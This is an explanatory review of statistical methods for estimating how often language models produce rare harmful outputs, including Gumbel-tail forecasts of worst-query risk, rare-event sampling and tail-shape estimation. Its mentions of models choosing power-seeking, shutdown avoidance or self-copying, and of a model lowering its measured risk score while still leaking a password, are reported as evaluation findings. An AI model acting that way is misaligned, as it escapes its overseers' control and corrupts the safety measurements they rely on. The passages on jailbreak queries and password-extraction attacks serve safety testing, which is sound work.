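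The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Most were the appearance of a particular token in the output, because the researchers could accurately calculate its true probability from the model's next-token probabilities. For single-token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for these rare events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

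An error of that size may be acceptable when the question is whether a failure occurs once in a thousand answers or once in a hundred million. But the tests used only GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, with outputs of at most 50 tokens, and the events tested had good substitute signals. Harmful answers have no such obvious signal and are often much longer, so nobody yet knows how well the method would estimate their rate. Like the method of Angell and colleagues, this one requires the model's weights.

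### Markov chains and intermediate levels

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a technique from physics that changes one answer step by step. At each step, the program cuts the current answer at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours extreme values of a chosen score φ. Over time, this Markov chain produces answers in proportion to

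P(x) · exp(−λφ(x)),

where λ sets how strongly the chain favours extreme scores. The researchers run it with several values of λ and reweight the results to recover the original model's probabilities.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested its method on an 8-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories, and one of the scores measured how hard the text was to read. According to the paper's plain-language summary, 8 million generations were enough to study completions that should occur once in a hundred trillion samples, a rate too low to check by direct sampling. The method needs only completions, so in principle it could work on a closed model if the provider lets users continue from a partial answer.

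Some of the texts rated hardest to read were nonsense, with one syllable repeated dozens of times. The readability formula counts characters per word, so a very long nonsense word raises the difficulty score. A chain guided by an automated harm score might likewise find text that scores as harmful but wouldn't help anyone do harm.

The method also needs a score that changes gradually, because a plain verdict of harmful or harmless gives the chain no direction. Dorman and colleagues had to discard the parts of their chains that failed a convergence check, and some of their estimates for the rarest texts could still change substantially with longer runs. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

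Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of samples reach the first stage, and a tenth of those at each stage reach the next, six stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to a model's activations, so a tester needs access to them. Splitting also requires a score for how close a sample is to the event.

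### Searching for inputs that cause failures

Importance sampling can also draw inputs from the regions where a model fails most. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it to look for rare mistakes by three models on school mathematics problems. They made the problems from templates with blanks for names and numbers, and each template could produce about 100,000 problems.

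The failures were concentrated in a few inputs. In one template, about 82% of the mistakes by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort came from problems in which a certain fraction was 2/7. The researchers found such patterns with the cross-entropy method, which first fills the template's blanks at random, then makes the values that appear in failures more likely in the next round. The final estimate corrects for this by weighting each failure by the input's probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the search, so inputs that the search made more likely count for less.

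In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to get an equally precise estimate. It also revealed differences that ordinary accuracy scores would not show. On one template, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

The tester doesn't need the model's weights, but needs a list of features to vary and a reliable way to recognise mistakes. School mathematics provides both. For harmful requests, someone would have to choose which features of the wording to vary, and a judge would have to assess the answers in place of an answer key. The search also needs at least one failure to start from, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures. They took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which filters out many one-off errors. Their estimates therefore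 describe inputs on which a model fails consistently, and would miss most of the output tail that Angell and colleagues measured.

### Estimates that need no failing input

The Alignment Research Center uses a hypothetical example to show how a tester could estimate the probability of a failure that has never occurred. In it, a catastrophe detector triggers only when 20 internal features are all unusually strong. If each feature is strong 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability that the detector triggers is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to confirm by sampling. But if the features always became strong together, the probability would be 1%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the tester understands the links between them.

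The center has since made this approach work in a simple setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Their method starts with a mathematical description of all possible inputs instead of running individual inputs through the network. It then calculates how each layer changes the averages, correlations and some more complex relationships among the network's internal values. At the last layer, this gives an estimate of the average output, or of the probability that the output exceeds a threshold.

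The method is especially useful for rare events. If an event has a small probability p, estimating it from N direct samples typically gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np). Once p falls below 1/N, this error exceeds 100%, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Wu and colleagues ran their method with about the computing power of N = 5,695 direct samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about one in 570,000.

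These networks were far simpler than a language model, with few layers and 256 units in each. The most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The method also needs the network's weights and an exact mathematical description of its inputs, which nobody has for the requests people send to a chatbot. Most importantly, its accuracy guarantees cover only random weights. Training creates structure that the calculation leaves out, including whatever makes a model refuse. Wu and colleagues suggest modelling the trained structure separately from the remaining randomness, but have not yet developed a way to do so.

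## Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A released model receives millions of different requests, and the worst of them will probably be worse than anything in a test of a few hundred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposed a way to predict how much worse. The researchers measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer, and extrapolate from the highest ones. They can do this even if no query in the test produced a harmful answer. A pass-or-fail result may look the same whether the most dangerous query has a one in 100 chance of a harmful answer or one in ten billion, but the elicitation probabilities show the difference.

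### Three quantities to forecast

If users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. It is the elicitation probability of the most effective prompt, which anyone who finds it could reuse or share.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. If the level is 0.5, it is the share of queries that get a harmful answer more often than not.

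The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 1,000 queries has a 0.001 probability of producing a harmful response, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one does, is 63%. One query with a probability of 0.63 among 999 safe ones gives the same aggregate risk, but the worst-query risk is 630 times as high. A developer could remove the risk in the second case by blocking one prompt, but doing so in the first case would barely reduce it.

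All three forecasts use Q(n), the elicitation probability that one in n queries reaches. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) itself as the forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries. To forecast the behaviour frequency, they find the n at which Q(n) equals the chosen level and take 1/n. To forecast the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, drawing most probabilities from the test results and the highest ones from the forecast.

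### The Gumbel-tail method

Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude but can't exceed 1. The method therefore starts by converting each one to a score without a ceiling, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of 0.0001 becomes a score of −2.22, 0.001 becomes −1.93, and 0.5 becomes 0.37. The score grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, and the ranking of the queries stays the same.

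The method then assumes that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. If such a distribution has location μ and scale β, the share of queries scoring above ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β).

Far out in the tail, ε is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

To estimate a and b, the researchers need a value of S for each high score. The highest of m test scores gets 1/(m + 1), the second highest 2/(m + 1), and so on. They fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares and extend it to the point where S equals 1/n:

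ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b. Converting ψ(n) back to a probability gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose the top 1% of test queries start at p = 0.0001 and the top 0.1% start at p = 0.001. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold reduction in the share of queries.

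| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 0.29 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to get a harmful answer about once in 50 tries. The forecast probability of a harmful answer exceeds 0.5 for about one query in 100 billion, and this fraction is the behaviour frequency for that level.

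The fitted line always rises, so the forecast probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. If a model's most dangerous possible query had an elicitation probability of 0.1, the method would eventually forecast a higher value. Similarly, the Beta model of Feng and colleagues implies that every request will eventually be broken.

Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel tail by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Jones and colleagues reason that trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst query might follow a similar line. This is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works.

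### Forecasts for dangerous substances

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries meant to get harmful information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

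Sampling many answers to each of 1.9 million queries would have taken a great deal of compute. In most tests, the researchers instead calculated the model's probability of writing one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which takes a single pass through the model. For the behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it.

They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores ψ are normally distributed and estimates that distribution from the whole test set. The next table gives the average errors in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets. It includes the tests of misaligned actions described below.

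| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Substances, worst-query risk | 1.7 (47-fold) | 2.4 (235-fold) |
| Substances, behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
| Substances, aggregate risk | 1.3 (19-fold) | 2.5 (330-fold) |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1-fold) | 0.12 (1.3-fold) |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.0 (11-fold) | 4.1 (12,500-fold) |

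For the substances, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The forecasts were therefore usually decent but occasionally useless, and the method doesn't indicate which kind a developer has. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten.

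Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten, compared with less than 0.1 for the log-normal fit. Errors did not clearly grow with deployment size. This is weak evidence that forecasts for larger deployments are as good as those for smaller ones, because with 100,000 queries per substance, only one split into test and deployment sets was possible once the deployment set reached 50,000.

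The log-normal fit was especially bad at forecasting the behaviour frequency, and it got worse with more data. It predicts extreme queries from ordinary ones, and a moderate error in the height of the tail becomes an enormous error in how often queries exceed a given level. Averaging forecasts over many random test sets halved the Gumbel-tail method's error on this measure but barely changed the log-normal error. This suggests that about half of the Gumbel-tail error came from which queries happened to be tested, while the log-normal fit had the wrong shape.

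Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the rate for an unbiased forecast. But even if a forecaster knew Q(n) exactly, the worst of n queries would exceed it about 63% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is close to 0.63. By that standard, the Gumbel-tail method is more cautious than it appears when 34% is compared with 50%.

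### A test with sampled answers

The fixed sentences were nearly always very improbable, so these tests mostly compared tiny probabilities. A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key word. They used only substances for which no query in a first batch of 100 had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

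The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.29 when assuming that the worst deployment query would match the worst test query. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above it in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the method predicted a crossing that didn't happen.

The average error here was 0.17 powers of ten, which isn't comparable with the 1.7 in the main tests. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so if the worst test query has a probability of 0.3, the worst deployment query can be at most 3.3 times as high. Sampling noise also tends to inflate the highest estimates, but the researchers measured the deployment queries in the same way, so this bias would not show up as a forecasting error.

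### Forecasts of misaligned actions

A model can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, such as a patient medical adviser. They gave the model these prompts along with 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The rare inputs were system prompts that made the model choose the misaligned answer.

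The worst-query forecasts had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights this comparison. But the comparison includes questions on which the test had already revealed a misaligned choice. On questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, the forecasts had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

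The difference in behaviour frequency was again much larger, as the table above shows. The researchers acknowledge that a model that picks between two options may also act differently when it has real tools and no list of choices.

The forecasts could also help decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. A cheap model can write many attacks for the price of a few from a better model, and the forecasts predict which option will find the worse query. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

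### How far ten points can reach

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores range in rarity from one in 100 queries to one in 1,000, so the line is fitted to a single tenfold range. A forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line over two more tenfold ranges.

Small errors in the starting values grow in the forecast. Suppose the top 0.1% in the worked example had started at 0.0005 or 0.002 instead of 0.001. The forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would then be 0.006 or 0.06 instead of 0.02. For the one-in-a-billion query, it would be 0.09 or 0.56 instead of 0.29. Using ten points averages out some of this noise, but the researchers list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

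*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that chance variation in the top ten scores also tends to push the forecast up. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds, but that score's rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The tenth-highest score has almost no such error, so the fitted line usually climbs too fast. This probably explains some of the overestimates in the original tests. Other rules for placing the points on the plot would remove the bias but not the noise.

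The straight line may also be the wrong shape. Its forecast will be too high if the tail of the scores is lighter than exponential, and too low if the tail is heavier. Even a tail in the Gumbel family, such as the normal distribution's, can bend over the range of the forecast. A later test found cases where fitted tails did not match language models' scores.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have required millions of queries. They expect the method to extend smoothly to larger deployments. But forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude, and no experiment has checked the method over that range.

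### Rare kinds of query

Anthropic's summary compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method can go wrong, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer don't reveal the drop.

A deployment can contain something similar. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind with an elicitation probability of 0.5. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. A line fitted to the other queries doesn't reflect them. The test and deployment queries come from the same distribution in this example, so meeting that assumption doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

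The original experiments made such surprises unlikely, because one model had written all the queries for a substance from the same instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, using the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than weapon instructions, but the direction of the error is worrying, because the method's errors on uniform queries had mostly been overestimates.

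### When the deployment queries differ

The forecast can be even worse if the test queries come from a different source than the deployment queries. In a game where a model had to protect a password, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions can be extremely close by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment, so a developer can't confirm the assumption by checking that typical traffic looks the same.

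Some evidence suggests that ordinary traffic is stable enough to predict averages. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast misbehaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations between releases alone would have caused forecast errors of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. The largest actual error was 21-fold, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real product closely enough.

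Forecasts based on older conversations (WildChat, from 2023 and 2024) were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent traffic. None of these comparisons concerns the worst query, and the most dangerous queries can change a lot without much effect on an average.

Angell and colleagues tested worst-case predictions more directly, using their cheaper estimates of each query's risk. If F(t) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most t, the chance that the worst of n independent queries exceeds t is

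1 − F(t)ⁿ.

They estimated F from a test set of 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and reliably predicted the worst case in the other 70%, the deployment set. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The split was also random, so nearly every request in the deployment set had other paraphrases in the test set. The result shows that the approach can predict the worst case among new wordings of known requests, which is much easier than predicting it among new requests.

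The assumption does not hold for attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who send queries without reacting to the answers, so the forecast does not estimate how many attempts an attacker who learns from each refusal would need.

The forecast also differs from real harm because it relies on proxies. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other sentences, so the probability of one fixed sentence understates the risk of harm. Counting key words can overstate it, because a harmless answer may contain the word. If the error varies between queries, it can change which ten queries score highest and the slope of the line through them.

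### Training for a forecastable tail

Better statistics can't predict a model's scores on a rare kind of query if they are unrelated to its scores on common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They make a Gumbel-tail forecast from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error between the forecast and the highest deployment scores.

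A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score. Because all prompts share the model's weights, lowering one prompt's score can still raise another's, so the researchers also measured the risk after training.

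The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, in the password game. Each test set had 44 prompts, and each simulated deployment had 891. About three prompts in 1,000 were especially strong attacks, so most test sets had none. On passwords left out of training, the method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Ordinary training to lower the risk and a statistical correction of the forecasts each cut it less than sixfold. The method and ordinary training both lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

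In a second setting, an agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps, and layouts with many traps were rare. The new method reduced the error 14-fold, but training the agent to do better at the task reduced it 15-fold. After a statistical correction to both forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold with the new method and 26-fold with the task training.

Part of the improvement arises because training can squeeze the highest scores closer together, which shrinks the forecast error without making the tail any straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the method cut the squared error 185-fold, but by a measure that corrects for the narrower spread, the error was about five times as large as before training.

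Schwarzer and Niekum also developed a version that keeps the scores near their original values and limits the squeezing. It cut the error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and most of this gain remained after the correction. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 WildChat prompt sets not used in training.

The training first needs a deployment-sized set of prompts, so it would help most when a developer makes many later forecasts from small tests. It also can't prepare a model for kinds of prompt missing from both sets. A model might learn to lower its measured score while still misbehaving, such as by revealing the password later in its answer. The researchers checked for this in a 4-billion-parameter model by sampling 8,064 longer answers. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

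### Forecasts in system cards

No developer seems to have published a worst-query forecast in a system card. The closest figures are OpenAI's forecasts of average rates, which use the simulation method of Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted, for instance, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT would violate the harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated the previous model's deployment and compared the results with real traffic, the median error was only a factor of 1.2. But it couldn't check the forecasts it had published for that model, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

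An average rate is useful for failures that happen every day, but a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues point out this limit and suggest oversampling risky conversations, similar to importance sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites the same limit as a reason for its method, which estimates the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's weights.

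OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model withstands all of n attacks by automated attackers that adapt to its answers, for different values of n. This is closer to an aggregate risk. These attackers are more realistic than the fixed queries in the Gumbel-tail tests, but OpenAI did not extrapolate the results beyond the number of attacks it ran.

A worst-query forecast would also be harder to check after release than a forecast of the average rate, because the developer would have to estimate elicitation probabilities for a huge number of live queries, most of which users send only once.

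## A test of whether tail shape distinguishes language models

The Gumbel-tail forecast assumes a particular shape for the tail. If the shape varied from model to model, measuring it might reveal risks that averages don't show. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether two models with the same average toxicity, and the same average in their worst tenth of answers, could still differ in how heavy the tail is. It found no such pair among the four open models it compared, and the analysis produced three false findings before reaching that result.

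### Equal averages with different tails

Conditional value-at-risk, a statistic from finance, is the average of all scores above a chosen quantile. With the quantile at 90%, it gives the average toxicity of a model's worst tenth of answers. It does not measure how spread out the scores in that tenth are.

To measure the spread, a tester picks a high threshold and looks at the excesses, the amounts by which scores exceed it. For most common distributions, the excesses come closer to a Generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. In that distribution, the share of excesses larger than y is

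(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), a special case of a formula in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019). Two models can therefore have the same worst-tenth average but different tail indices, and even a small difference in ξ could matter a great deal for the rarest answers. Suppose both models have the same 90% quantile and an average excess of 1, but the first has ξ = 0 and σ = 1, while the second has ξ = 0.1 and σ = 0.9. The second model exceeds the quantile by more than 5 about 1.8 times as often as the first, by more than 10 about 12.5 times as often, and by more than 20 about 4,000 times as often.

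### Four models and five checks

The four models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 text fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, scored every continuation between 0 and 1. With one continuation per prompt, a high score can come from an unusual prompt or from a rare output to an ordinary prompt, so the test cannot separate the input tail from the output tail.

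Zhou set five checks before the full runs. A pair of models had to have nearly the same average toxicity and nearly the same worst-tenth average. Each model needed at least 500 scores above the threshold. The Generalized Pareto distribution had to fit those scores according to the Anderson–Darling test, which compares data with a theoretical distribution. The estimate of ξ had to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moved two percentage points up or down. If a pair passed all five checks, its tail indices also had to differ by more than 0.10, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap.

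The checks on the averages required the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie inside a narrow band. For average toxicity, the band allowed a shift of about 10%, such as from 0.003 to 0.0033. Finding no significant difference would not have shown that the averages were equal, because a small test can miss a large difference.

### A difference that shrank from 0.28 to 0.009

The first false finding came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which compared Qwen with a copy of Qwen that had random noise added to the numbers representing the input text. The estimated tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference shrank to 0.009.

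The pilot used only the top 5% of scores, which left 100 per version. The standard error of an estimated tail index ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n for n extreme scores. Here that is about 0.18 for each estimate and 0.26 for the difference, so a gap of 0.28 could easily arise by chance.

Zhou warns that someone doing a naive analysis would have published this result. The 95% intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, were a reason to doubt it. But every version in the pilot passed the test of fit, because 100 scores are compatible with many different tails.

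### Scores that can't exceed 1

With 30,000 prompts, all four models seemed to have extremely heavy tails. This result changed completely when Zhou converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. The table also uses a different threshold, because the distribution fitted all four sets of converted scores only in the top 1%.

| Model | ξ, original scores, top 5% | ξ, logit scale, top 1% |
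|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 |

The values in the middle column can't describe the far tail of a score that cannot exceed 1. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) points out that a Generalized Pareto distribution with a tail index above 1 has an infinite mean. Mistral-Nemo's 1.210 would therefore imply infinite average toxicity among its worst answers. The goodness-of-fit test also rejected three of the four fits in this column. Switching to the logit scale changed Mistral-Nemo's tail from the heaviest to the lightest.

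Zhou attributes the problem to the cap. Detoxify scored a threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument all between 0.995 and 0.998. Of the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's scores, 14% were above 0.9. When scores cluster just below a cap, the estimated tail index moves towards −1, and for this top 1% it was −1.01 on the original scale. The same model had a tail index of 1.21 or −1.01, depending on the threshold.

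But crowding under the cap pushes the estimate down, so it doesn't explain the high values. These probably come from scores near the bottom of the scale. Even in its worst tenth of answers, Qwen's average score in the pilot was only about 0.02, and scores this low are nearly proportional to the exponential of their logits. If the share of answers above a given logit falls by a factor of e with each additional unit, then the share above a score s is proportional to 1/s, a power law with a tail index of 1 that holds until the scores approach the cap.

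The tail index depends on the measurement scale, so the logit result should not be treated as the true shape of the tail either. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) showed this dependence with wave heights from the North Sea. The heights had a tail index of −0.12, which implies a maximum possible height. Their squares, which are proportional to the waves' force on a platform, had an index of 0.11, which implies no maximum. The estimated height of the 100-year wave was 14.66 metres when the analysis used heights and 16.27 metres when it used their squares.

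The word "heavy" can mean something different when scores are capped. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses rewards between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1. In the Generalized Pareto formula, that corresponds to a strongly negative ξ. The method estimates the tail for each prompt to decide how far to trust the highest-scoring answers, and it performed better than fixed rules in the paper's tests. A rough estimate can be useful for that decision but too imprecise to rank models.

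Neither scale measures harm directly. A Detoxify score of 0.998 rather than 0.995 means the classifier is more confident, not necessarily that the text is more harmful.

### One successful threshold out of five

A lower threshold gives more data but includes ordinary scores that may not follow the Generalized Pareto formula, while a higher one leaves few scores to fit. Zhou therefore compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%.

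One of these 30 comparisons seemed to succeed. At the top 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar averages, the distribution fitted both, and their tail indices differed by 0.139 with intervals that didn't overlap. Reporting only this threshold would have given a significant result.

The stability check rejected the pair because Qwen's estimate changed too much at neighbouring thresholds. Zhou writes that it moved by more than 0.05 at both the top 5% and the top 1%. But the reported estimates for the top 3% and the top 1% are 0.008 and −0.004, so only the top 5% can have caused the rejection. Across a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17, larger than the supposed difference between the two models.

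### How many extreme scores are enough

The standard error leads to a rule for planning such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two tail indices, with a 5% risk of a false positive, a tester needs at least

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / d²

scores above the threshold for each model. With ξ close to zero and d = 0.10, that is about 1,570 extreme scores, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

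| Difference in ξ | Extreme scores per model | Prompts, top 5% | Prompts, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |

Few safety benchmarks are this large. That many answers are also hard to label by hand, so a tester has to rely on an automated classifier and its scale.

Even these numbers are too low for Zhou's rule, which requires that the intervals not overlap and is therefore stricter than an ordinary significance test. In simulations with known tail indices, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. More data would hardly help, because the rule also requires an estimated difference of at least 0.10, and about half of all estimates would fall below that. With 1,500 extreme scores, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials. When there was no difference,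 it gave a false positive in at most 4% of trials.

### A single comparable pair

Zhou planned to use the top 5% of the original scores, but based the final verdict on the top 1% of the logit scores because the distribution fitted all four models there. Zhou acknowledges making this choice after seeing the data, though no pair passed every check at any of the five thresholds.

Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in both average toxicity and worst-tenth average to compare. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. The two other pairs of smaller models had similar average toxicity but not clearly similar worst-tenth averages. Mistral-Nemo's averages were 2.3 to 2.8 times those of the other models, so a tester wouldn't need the tail index to tell it apart.

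The final comparison was also much weaker than the 46% suggests. The top 1% of 30,000 scores is about 300, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. With intervals as wide as the study's, the two estimates had to differ by about 0.22 to pass. If the true difference was 0.10, the chance of that was only about 6%. Combining the two intervals gives a plausible range for the difference of about −0.06 to 0.25, which includes both no difference and a large one.

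A second way of scoring the continuations was inconclusive. Zhou measured how improbable each one was under Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four tested models, including that model's own continuations. This score has no upper limit. The Generalized Pareto distribution didn't fit the scores for any of the models, perhaps because the highest ones came from a mixture of website code, boilerplate and stray formatting, so the protocol stopped before the comparison of tail indices.

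The study shows how easily a tester can find a false difference in tail shape, but provides little evidence that real differences don't exist. The protocol has never confirmed a true difference in real data, and the simulations tested only its final comparison, not the five checks that precede it.

### Ranking models by their worst answers

The worst-tenth average doesn't require an estimate of ξ, so these problems don't undermine it. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) used averages of this kind to rank 12 models on how well they followed instructions. It combined eight automatic measures into one score, then compared the models' average scores over the worst 1% of answers, the worst 10% and every other share up to 100%.

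Google's Flan-T5 came last in this ranking but sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats the others. A win rate ignores the size of each loss, so a model that often wins narrowly and sometimes fails completely can still do well. When ChatGPT scored the answers instead, the tail-aware method placed Flan-T5 eleventh, which supports the lower ranking.

The example is stronger evidence against win rates than for tail statistics, because a ranking that compared the models' quantiles without averaging their worst answers also put Flan-T5 eleventh. In the study's toxicity tests, the two methods mostly agreed.

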